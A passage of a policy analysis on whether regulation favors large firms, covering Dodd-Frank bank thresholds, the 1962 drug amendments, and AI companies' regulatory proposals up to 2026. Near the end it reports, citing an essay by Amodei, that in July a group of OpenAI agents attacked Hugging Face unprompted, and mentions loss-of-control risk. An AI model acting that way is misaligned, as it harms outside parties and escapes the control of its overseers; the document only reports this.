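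Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. If crossing $10 billion is expensive, some banks that would have grown slightly past it will stay below. The ratio of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion to those with $9 billion to $10 billion fell from 1.09 before the act to 0.42 afterwards, and the distortion appeared soon after the act passed. Using the same method, they found no regulatory cost at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began, or at $10 billion and $50 billion before the act, so the distortion is hard to attribute to anything except the law.

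The size of the banks that limit their growth to avoid the rules shows how much profit they will give up. Suppose a bank would be most profitable with $11 billion in assets, earning 1.6% on them, or $176 million a year. If it shrinks to $10 billion, it makes fewer loans but can drop its most expensive funding. In Alvero and colleagues' model, its return would rise to about 1.75%, so it would still earn about $175.25 million. Shrinking costs this bank $750,000 a year, or about 0.4% of its profit. If banks of this size shrink and slightly larger ones do not, complying must also cost about 0.4% of profit.

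Alvero and colleagues' full estimate of Dodd-Frank's cost was 0.41% of annual profit at the $10 billion asset threshold and another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to $4.16 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Surveys had put the cost much higher, at 1.8% of profit in one and 9.9% in another. The researchers suggest that banks may inflate their estimates to win regulatory relief.

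That is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair to the surveys. The threshold method measures only costs that begin at a given size. A mortgage rule that applies equally to banks with $9 billion and $11 billion gives neither bank a reason to shrink, so the method misses its cost. Alvero and colleagues also left out banks with less than $1 billion, which are most of the banks in the country. Their results are good evidence that Dodd-Frank's extra rules for larger banks were fairly cheap, but not that the rules small banks share with everyone else were.

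Their model also gives a result that critics of regulation could use. In a simulation of the whole market, banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained market share because of Dodd-Frank, although they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds, and the prospect of regulation discouraged new banks from opening, but the total number of banks fell by only 0.18%. A threshold can protect the smallest firms and still help the largest by discouraging those in between from growing.

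### The 2018 relief law

Congress moved several of these thresholds in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which Trump signed in May 2018. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Passage of the Economic Growth Act Modifies the Dodd-Frank Act* (2018) described banks with $10 billion or less in assets as the main beneficiaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes how lawmakers set thresholds law by law, so that a growing bank faces new requirements at a series of different sizes.

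| Rule | Before the 2018 law | After the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent examinations | Available below $1 billion | Available below $3 billion |
| Simpler quarterly reports | Available below $1 billion | Available below $5 billion |
| Cap on debit card fees | From $10 billion | From $10 billion |
| Stress tests run by the bank | From $10 billion | From $250 billion |
| Stricter stability rules | From $50 billion | From $250 billion, or from $100 billion if the Federal Reserve decides |

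The smallest banks gained less than the publicity suggested. Banking Exchange's *Reg burden hits small hardest* quotes an analyst saying that banks with less than $1 billion in assets already had several of the new exemptions. Banks also had to spend money unwinding systems they had built for the old rules. The largest change was for banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* explains that the Federal Reserve could still apply many of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but had to decide to do so. Large regional banks benefited from a campaign for relief that relied heavily on the troubles of community banks.

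Banks responded to the 2018 law much as Alvero and colleagues' method would predict. The researchers' estimate of the cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half, and the extra cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. Some banks continued to stay just below $10 billion, probably because the cap on debit card fees still applied above it. These estimates rest on only about a year of data.

### Why so few new banks opened

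Americans founded an average of more than 130 banks a year between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. The timing suggests that Dodd-Frank contributed to the drop, but near-zero interest rates and a weak economy may have as well.

Low rates hurt new banks more than old ones. An established bank still collects interest on loans it made when rates were higher. A new bank has no such loans, and it keeps much of its money in very short-term lending to other banks, which pays little when rates are low. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) found that the correlation between interest margins and the Federal Reserve's short-term rate was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones.

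To separate these causes, Adams and Gramlich estimated how interest rates, population, income and other local conditions had affected bank openings in each county since 1976. They also allowed for a general change from 2010 onwards, which would include the effect of Dodd-Frank. Their model predicted 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. With the economic conditions of 2013 but without the general change, it predicted 34. At least 75% of the decline would therefore have happened without any new regulation. That figure combines the effects of low interest rates and weak demand for banking, which Adams and Gramlich do not report separately.

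They then reversed the exercise, keeping the healthy economy of 2006 and adding the general change after 2010. The model predicted only nine new banks, a decline of 94%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because either set of conditions alone would have discouraged most founders. If the economy discourages three in four founders, and the change after 2010 discourages more than nine in ten of the rest, almost nobody opens a bank.

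That "something else" could equally be Dodd-Frank, caution after the crisis, or an unusual effect of near-zero interest rates. In 2009 federal regulators also extended the period for which a new bank must follow its approved business plan from three years to seven. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could explain anywhere from none of the decline to over 90% of it, so citing the 75% figure as proof that regulation caused the other 25% misreads the study.

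Low interest rates cannot fully explain why so few new banks have opened. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5% in 2023, and community banks' income rose, but only nine new banks opened that year. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) studied 1960 to 2023 and found that technology mattered most. A bank once had to build a branch to win customers in a town, which left room for a local competitor. Now a large bank can serve the same customers through an app that a new bank would struggle to match.

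Jones and colleagues found that regulation had a smaller effect. Even a large reduction in both regulation and the capital that founders must raise would produce only a few more banks a year. They give the increase as 13 in one place and five or six in another, both far below the average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006. But their measures are crude. They measured regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers rules for the entire economy. They measured technology by national investment in computers and software, which has grown for decades, so it could also reflect the effect of anything else that grew steadily over the same period.

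### A decline that began in the 1980s

Congressional Research Service totals show that the number of American banks fell about 4.2% a year from 1986 to 2000 and 3% a year from 2000 to 2014. Siems's figures for commercial banks alone show a decline of about 3.4% a year from 2015 to 2024. Siems and Ross say the decline accelerated after 2010, but it was slower than in the late 1980s and 1990s.

The smallest banks account for most of the long decline in the number of banks. About 14,000 banks had less than $100 million in assets in 1984, and 1,872 did in 2014. Some of them outgrew the category, since inflation alone would push many banks past $100 million over 30 years. According to figures that Peirce and colleagues take from a federal study, banks that started below $100 million were more likely than those of any other size to survive from 1984 to 2011. Banks with more than $10 billion in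 assets held less than 30% of the industry's assets in 1984 and more than 80% in 2014.

The main change after 2010 was that new banks stopped replacing those that disappeared. Nearly 4,900 banks opened between 1984 and 2011, partly offsetting some 12,500 mergers and consolidations and 2,500 failures. Mergers had become less common, falling from an average of 346 a year between 1985 and 2000 to 182 a year between 2000 and 2011.

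Some researchers see a larger effect from Dodd-Frank. Burns cites a 2015 report in which Marshall Lux and Robert Greene found that community banks lost market share twice as fast after the act as before it. Higher costs for small banks could explain the faster loss, but so could technology that favors large banks, and comparing the two periods can't separate these explanations.

### Whether the burden is undue

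Kaufman (2018), then a law student at Boston University, argued in *Too Small to Succeed?* that, contrary to the usual complaint, most of Dodd-Frank's rules did not put community banks at an unfair disadvantage against large ones. Fewer than half of the rules were expected to affect community banks directly, and many of those included exemptions or simpler terms. Community banks also had plenty of political influence. In 2016, 329 members of the House and 70 senators signed letters urging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider the burden on these banks.

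Kaufman's argument is strongest against the claim that Congress wrote the law for large banks. It is less convincing about costs, because Kaufman relied mostly on the text of the rules and acknowledged that there was little data on their costs. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Dodd-Frank Affects Small Bank Costs* concluded that the new mortgage rules probably had a significant effect on small banks despite a wide range of exemptions. Home loans are a large part of many small banks' business, so a single mortgage rule can affect them heavily even if many other rules apply only to large banks.

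Even a high cost may be justified if it prevents another crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains that the failure of a large bank can destabilize the financial system, which is why Congress wanted stricter rules for banks above $50 billion. Small banks also have an interest in preventing crises. By one estimate that Peirce and colleagues cite, more than 5% of community banks failed during the last one, and the law's supporters presented them as victims of larger banks' gambles.

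If another crisis would cost the economy $10 trillion, a law that costs $64.5 billion a year would, by a rough calculation, pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a crisis by about 0.65 percentage points. If the law costs much less, as Alvero and colleagues estimate, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Nobody has reliably measured how much Dodd-Frank reduced the risk, and Burns doubts that it made the system safer at all. The calculation also doesn't show whether rules for the smallest banks add anything to stability, and a bank with 25 employees is very unlikely to start a national crisis.

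The case for strict rules is stronger for larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets, within the range where the 2018 law had made the stricter rules optional. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed. Columbia Business School's *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse* cited the bank failures as a reason to distrust banks' complaints about cost. Alvero and colleagues' study supports that distrust, but it measured only the rules' cost to banks and their business borrowers, and did not test whether the rules would have prevented a failure.

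## Historical and cross-country comparisons: drug approval and firm size

The large drug manufacturers opposed the 1962 amendments, but they could still have profited from them. Since the early 1970s, economists have compared the drug industry before and after 1962, and the American industry with the British one, to find out how the law affected the supply of new drugs and which companies it hurt.

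### What changed in 1962

Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after sending the FDA evidence that it was safe, unless the agency objected. The amendments went much further, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Besides proving that its drug worked, a company now had to send the FDA animal test results and a plan for human tests before trying the drug on people. The FDA also gained authority over advertising claims, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency missed its deadline. The average wait for approval grew from about seven months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967.

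The new control over human testing closed a gap that thalidomide had exposed. An FDA reviewer kept the drug off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety under the 1938 law. But the company that hoped to sell it had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, which it could do without permission.

From 1957 to 1961, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the United States, meaning compounds not previously sold there as drugs. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. By one estimate, the cost of developing each one rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972.

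The amendments could explain this, but so could several other things. Companies may have already made the easiest discoveries during the boom of the 1950s. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new methods anyway to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that they would have become more cautious even if the FDA had done nothing. FDA officials said that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed and only the unimportant ones had disappeared.

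### Peltzman's before-and-after comparison

In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand before the law, from 1948 to 1962, using measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 if that relationship had continued, and attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

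Peltzman compared the value of the missing drugs with the benefit of keeping ineffective ones off the market. He concluded that the law harmed consumers, on net, as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions would, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. If Americans spent $4 billion a year on prescriptions, such a tax would total $200 million to $400 million.

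The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is that it attributes the whole shortfall in new drugs to the 1962 law. If chemists had run out of easy antibiotics that year, demand for drugs would not have changed, so his model would still have predicted as many new drugs as before, and he would have attributed the drop to the law. Temin's objection that much of the decline came before 1962 also applies here, because a model based on boom years is likely to predict too many drugs afterwards.

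Martin Baily tried to address the first problem in 1972 by including a measure of how many discoveries companies had already made. He found the amendments more than tripled the research spending needed for a new drug. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, that measure no longer had a statistically significant effect, so it could not reliably separate the effect of exhausted science from that of regulation.

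### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same published research. Thalidomide had harmed many British babies, but Britain's regulatory response was milder. From 1963 a committee reviewed new drugs for safety before they went on sale, much as the FDA had done since 1938. Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

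They measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered per dollar of research spending, assuming about five years between the spending and the launch.

| Period | New drugs per $10 million of research, United States | New drugs per $10 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the causes of the British decline affected American research equally, they account for a factor of 2.8, which leaves a factor of about 2.1 for the amendments. Using more detailed models, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

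Some flaws in this comparison make the estimate too low. Britain tightened its own rules in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States also had to satisfy the FDA. Grabowski and colleagues attributed none of the British decline to either set of rules. Other flaws could make it too high. The researchers had only two years of British data from before the amendments, so an unusual year could distort the baseline. American companies may also have become more cautious than British ones after thalidomide for reasons other than the law, such as a greater fear of lawsuits.

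Britain began to require proof of effectiveness later than the United States, which allows a rough check on the American evidence. British research productivity then fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. This fits the view that such rules are expensive, although companies must have started work on most of those drugs years earlier.

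### What the missing drugs were worth

The fall in the number of new drugs would matter much less if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman tested this possibility using the judgments of hospitals, state welfare agencies' expert panels and the American Medical Association. By their standards, fewer than 10% of new compounds were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Sales figures also suggest that the law kept out good drugs as well as bad ones. Compounds introduced in the previous five years accounted for 20% of drug sales in 1961 but only 5.5% in 1971, so their share of sales fell about as fast as their number.

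The FDA's review of older drugs makes the amendments look better. Congress had also required proof that drugs approved since 1938 worked, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess them. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or about 30%, ineffective. This is compatible with Peltzman's figure, because most of those products were new combinations, doses or brands of existing compounds, which he did not count. His comparison may therefore miss much of the amendments' benefit.

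Sales are also a poor guide to whether a drug works. Many patients would recover without treatment but credit whatever they took, and a company can sell a mediocre drug by advertising it well. Only a trial that compares similar groups of patients can show whether a drug works, and the results are usually disappointing. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives success rates for each stage of testing. Of 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 60 reach the second phase, which usually provides the first real evidence of whether they work. Only 22 go on to the large final trials, 14 reach the FDA, and 12 or 13 win approval.

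Alzheimer's disease is an extreme case. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* reports that of 230 compounds companies tested between 2002 and 2012, 229 failed, mostly because they worked no better than a placebo or were too toxic. The old safety law might have stopped the toxic ones, but it would have let companies sell the harmless, ineffective ones to families with very few alternatives.

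This protection delays approval, which can do great harm when a drug works. The Becker Friedman Institute also describes work by the economist Casey Mulligan, who estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Few drugs are nearly as valuable as a vaccine in a pandemic, so the figure is a poor guide to the average approval. But it shows why an estimate of the amendments' net effect depends so heavily on a few very good drugs.

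### Which companies lost

None of this shows whether the law helped large companies against small ones. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies introduced the new compounds and measured each company's share by what its new drugs earned in their first three years on sale.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compounds | 233 | 93 | 76 |
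| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Some of the drop from 51 companies to 23 is to be expected, because the number of new drugs fell by two-thirds, leaving fewer companies of any size with one. The doubling of the largest companies' share of new-drug sales is harder to dismiss. Their new drugs earned about $290 million in the first period and $350 million in the last, roughly flat after inflation, while everyone else's fell from about $930 million to $370 million. Still, with only 76 drugs in the last period, a few bestsellers could have changed these figures a lot, and the largest companies' share of the whole market did not grow.

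Grabowski and Vernon thought large companies coped better partly because they operated abroad. A multinational could test a compound in a country with looser rules and repeat the trials in the United States only if the compound looked promising. It could also earn money from foreign sales while the FDA was deciding. Fifteen large American companies did nearly all their first human tests at home before 1966, but about half of them abroad by 1974. A small domestic company could license its drug to a foreign one instead, but arranging this took time and money.

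The best evidence that approval rules favored large companies comes from Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990). Thomas, who had worked on the earlier comparison with Britain, again used British trends but separated American companies by research spending. FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at small companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently benefited overall because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the decline.

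Of the three American precedents, this comes closest to a measured case of raising rivals' costs. The mechanism is plausible because a company with established drugs faced competition from far fewer new drugs in 1971 than in 1961, so it could gain even though research had become a worse investment. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the industry's return on research into new drugs fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

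Thomas's result has the same problems as the British comparison, and another that comes from comparing companies by size. Better safety testing, for example, would have become a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones even without the amendments. British trends can correct for that only if it affected small and large companies there as it did in the United States. If Thomas is right, the largest manufacturers opposed a law that then helped them.

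### Why large companies get faster approvals

Large companies also do better once they have submitted a drug. Carpenter and colleagues examined 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Within 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15% of those from small ones. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never won approval. Most earlier studies had left out unapproved drugs, and including them more than doubled the estimated effect of company size.

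A company's history with the agency explained 30% to 55% of the advantage, as Carpenter's theoretical model had predicted. A company with six more past applications than another could expect approval about three months sooner. A company's history and the benefit of being early to treat a disease together explained as much as 70% of the advantage. The evidence on early entry is weaker, because the effect disappeared when Carpenter and colleagues controlled for broad categories of disease.

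They also tested whether political influence explained the advantage. If it did, American companies should have got faster approvals than foreign ones, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns. Foreign companies actually got their approvals about two months sooner. Long-established companies should also have been faster than young ones, but they waited longer. Companies that lobbied more got faster approvals in some of the models, but the link mostly disappeared once they controlled for the number of past applications.

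These tests count against the simplest version of capture, in which big American companies use their connections to get their drugs reviewed sooner, but cannot rule out subtler kinds. The lobbying figures are from 1997 and 1998, near the end of the period, and drug companies lobby mostly about other matters. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that the FDA may discourage small companies during clinical trials, before they apply. Drugs that companies abandon at that stage don't appear in the data.

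An extra three-month wait for a drug's approval costs a small company the same amount whether the cause is politics or unfamiliarity, but the remedies differ, because limits on lobbying would do nothing about unfamiliarity. More reviewers and firm deadlines might help. After the FDA began charging review fees in 1992, which paid for both, the estimated benefit of having submitted past applications fell by about half. But the overall advantage of size barely changed, so small companies remained at a disadvantage.

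### What it costs to develop a drug

Critics of approval rules often cite the cost of developing a drug as if it were the cost of getting one approved. Even the development cost is uncertain, with published estimates ranging from $314 million to $4.46 billion, mainly because researchers count different things.

Sertkaya and colleagues used data from thousands of clinical trial contracts to estimate that a successful drug costs $172.7 million in direct spending. The estimate rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failed drugs included, and to $879.3 million with the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

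Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, estimated the cost of developing 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Including the cost of failed drugs and of capital tied up during development, the median was $708 million and the average was $1.31 billion. A few very expensive drugs account for the difference, and without two of them the average falls to $950 million. A widely quoted estimate of $2.8 billion relies on confidential company data, so outsiders cannot check it.

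Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) gives the newest estimate and one of the highest. It puts the average cost of developing a drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The estimate covers only the 20 companies with the largest research budgets, and part of the increase arose because they had fewer late-stage drugs to spread their spending across. In 2010 the figure was $1.19 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* attributes most of the rise since then to more complex trials, patients who are harder to recruit, and competition between companies for the same patients.

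The FDA's review is a small part of any of these totals. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at 1.5% of direct spending and 2.9% of the full cost. Human trials before approval make up 53% of the full cost, laboratory and animal research 40%, and studies after approval the remaining 4%.

But 2.9% is far too low an estimate of what approval rules cost, because companies run many of their trials to satisfy the FDA. They would run some trials anyway, to find out whether a drug works and to persuade doctors and insurers to pay for it. The true cost of the rules is the cost of the extra testing they require plus the cost of waiting, and companies don't record that in their accounts. It is just as hard to decide whether the cost of failed drugs should count as a cost of regulation. A compound that does nothing fails for scientific reasons, but without the 1962 amendments a company might have been able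 to sell it.

The British comparison is still the best attempt to separate the two. If the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, they accounted for about half of that cost around 1970. Researchers cannot easily repeat the comparison for today's drugs, because Britain and most other rich countries now require similar evidence.

Small companies find research costs harder to bear, whatever the exact amount. Mulcahy and colleagues found that companies outside the top 20 spent 37.6% more on research than top-20 companies for each month that a patient spent in a trial. This suggests economies of scale, though small companies may also run different kinds of trials.

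Risk is probably the greater problem. If one in eight drugs that enter human trials succeeds, a company with a single candidate has a 12.5% chance of success, while a company with 20 unrelated candidates has about a 93% chance of at least one success. Even if both spend the same amount on each drug, the company with one candidate needs investors who can accept losing everything.

### Small companies as inventors and competitors

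Small companies originate about half of new drugs. If these costs simply protected large companies, small ones should have almost disappeared from drug development by now. In *No Contest*, a study for the think tank Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, Girvan traced 398 drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2022. "Emerging" companies, with less than $500 million in annual revenue or $200 million in research spending, took 206 of them into human trials, while large companies took 143. The emerging companies accounted for only 16% of the industry's research spending.

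That last comparison overstates the small companies' role, because Girvan credits a drug to whoever began testing it on people, even if a large company later paid for the final trials, which are the most expensive. The think tank also uses the study to argue that lower drug prices would do little harm to innovation. But other evidence also indicates that large companies depend heavily on outside inventors. According to Deloitte, the 20 biggest research spenders obtained 61% of their late-stage drugs from other organizations.

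Small companies that invented a promising drug usually used to sell or license it to a large company before launch, but this has become less common. *Emerging and Established Biopharma Renegotiate the Value of Clinical Innovation* (2019), by the health data company IQVIA, found that small companies launched 55% of the drugs they originated from 2013 to 2018, up from 41% in the previous five years. Small companies originated and launched 40% of all new American drugs in 2020, according to Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own*. In Girvan's data, emerging companies held the rights to 15 of the 20 drugs they had originated that won approval in 2022, though that is a small sample.

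A small company that sells its drug to a large one is still rewarded for inventing it, but the sale may do little for competition. When a new drug arrives for a disease that has only one treatment, the two sellers may have to compete on price. If the owner of the first treatment buys the new drug, patients still have a choice of drugs, but one company sets both prices. It could even stop developing the new one. If a different large company buys the new drug, the competition survives, and the buyer may get the drug to patients sooner. IQVIA found that small companies' drugs generally reached the market faster after an acquisition.

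Large companies still took 86% of worldwide revenue from drugs other than generics from 2013 to 2022, while emerging companies took 3%. These figures overstate how secure the large companies are, because an emerging company whose drug sells very well soon stops counting as emerging. Amgen and Gilead, founded in 1980 and 1987, grew into industry giants under the rules that Congress tightened in 1962. Approval costs did not prevent this growth, but nobody can count the companies that would have grown as large if the costs had been lower.

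Patents help explain why small companies survived. A start-up with no sales can raise hundreds of millions of dollars because a patent will keep others from copying its drug. Proof of effectiveness may also help. In the early 1960s, large manufacturers warned doctors against products from small, unknown firms. An unknown company can answer that warning with a convincing trial, which also helps investors and possible buyers judge what the drug is worth.

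A small company's independence also depends on how long investors are willing to wait. IQVIA (2026) reports that companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, but that development times matched the longest of the past decade. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* reports that, alongside the overall fall in funding, initial public offerings raised $3 billion, the least in ten years. Total funding was still well above its pre-pandemic level, and small companies made more deals with one another. But a start-up that runs out of money halfway through its trials will usually have to sell its drug, and the most likely buyer is a company that can afford to finish the trials.

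## Public statements and lobbying: what AI companies have asked for

The large drug manufacturers opposed the 1962 amendments, even though the stricter approval rules may have helped them. The leading AI companies have publicly asked for something like drug approval, first in 2023 and much more urgently in 2026. In between, when legislators wrote bills, several of these companies tried to stop or soften them.

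### Altman's license and the state bills

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above some level of capability. He also called for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back start-ups or open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing a few days later. But IBM's witness at the Senate hearing opposed a new agency, and Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

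OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe. In 2022 it told European Union officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time published in June 2023. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* notes that a high-risk classification would have brought stringent legal requirements. The two positions are compatible, since Altman's license was meant for models more powerful than GPT-3. Still, nobody had drafted the licensing rule OpenAI wanted, and legislators were about to adopt the European rule it resisted.

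By 2025 Altman had turned against licensing. In March OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In May, when Senator Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States required government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". This reversal is evidence against the view that his 2023 testimony began a steady campaign for licensing.

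Three state bills, none of which included a licensing requirement, gave AI companies specific proposals to support or oppose. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
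|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Worried at first about its effect on smaller companies, later supported it | Supported it once the governor signed | Governor signed a softer version in December 2025 |

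Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which put most of the largest developers against the strictest of the three bills, the reverse of what critics of AI licensing would expect. Elon Musk supported it, although his own AI company would have had to comply. The founders of more than 100 start-ups signed a letter against it, even though its size threshold exempted nearly all of their companies. Many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger companies and feared that those companies would stop releasing the models.

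Anthropic's lobbying weakened SB 1047. The company asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. A company that wanted a regulator to burden its rivals would have had little reason to ask for this. The bill protected small developers by covering only the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it partly for that reason, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

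The companies and their backers also put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

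Lobbying disclosures reveal little about AI companies' policy positions. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024. Federal law requires companies to list the bills they lobbied on but not what they asked for, so a company that supported a bill and one that opposed it can file nearly identical reports.

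### From transparency to a power to block

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he had thought that detailed safety rules would probably miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had since shown that AI posed a serious threat to computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow.

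He based his approach on how cars, aircraft and drugs are regulated, and above all on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised it "substantial financial backing".

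A power to block is a little milder than a license because, like the 1938 drug law, it would let a company go ahead unless the government objected. The difference would shrink if the tests took a long time.

In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He worries more about regulators delaying the uses of AI than about them delaying AI itself. A reader persuaded by his account might reasonably ask what would stop an AI regulator from becoming just as slow.

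The FAA is also an awkward model for anyone worried about capture. It had delegated much of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Amodei's private testers would at least be outsiders, though they could still come to depend on a few large clients.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that this proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The following month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It is hard to see how the request could have given any one of these rival companies an edge over the others, though employees often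 own shares, so they too might gain from less competition.

### September to December 2026

OpenAI moved back towards its 2023 position in September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The rules would include testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and an evaluation that models must pass before deployment. OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

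On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

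His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

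*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay's direction within nine hours. Philip Morris's rivals, by contrast, fought the tobacco bill and called it a gift to Marlboro. Anthropic's closest competitors would probably have noticed if it had designed its plan to hurt them. Their support fits a shared fear of the technology, but it also fits Stigler's older idea that an industry wants to control entry, since the leading developers could all gain if no one else entered the market.

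Berkowitz suggests that companies expecting a crackdown also had good reason to propose milder rules themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and members of Congress were looking for something to do about AI before the midterm elections.

OpenAI added an international proposal on September 21, shortly before Altman was due to address the United Nations (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI risks*). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for national and international standards that complement each other and for common ways to measure risks and report incidents. It also argues that the United States should take the lead.

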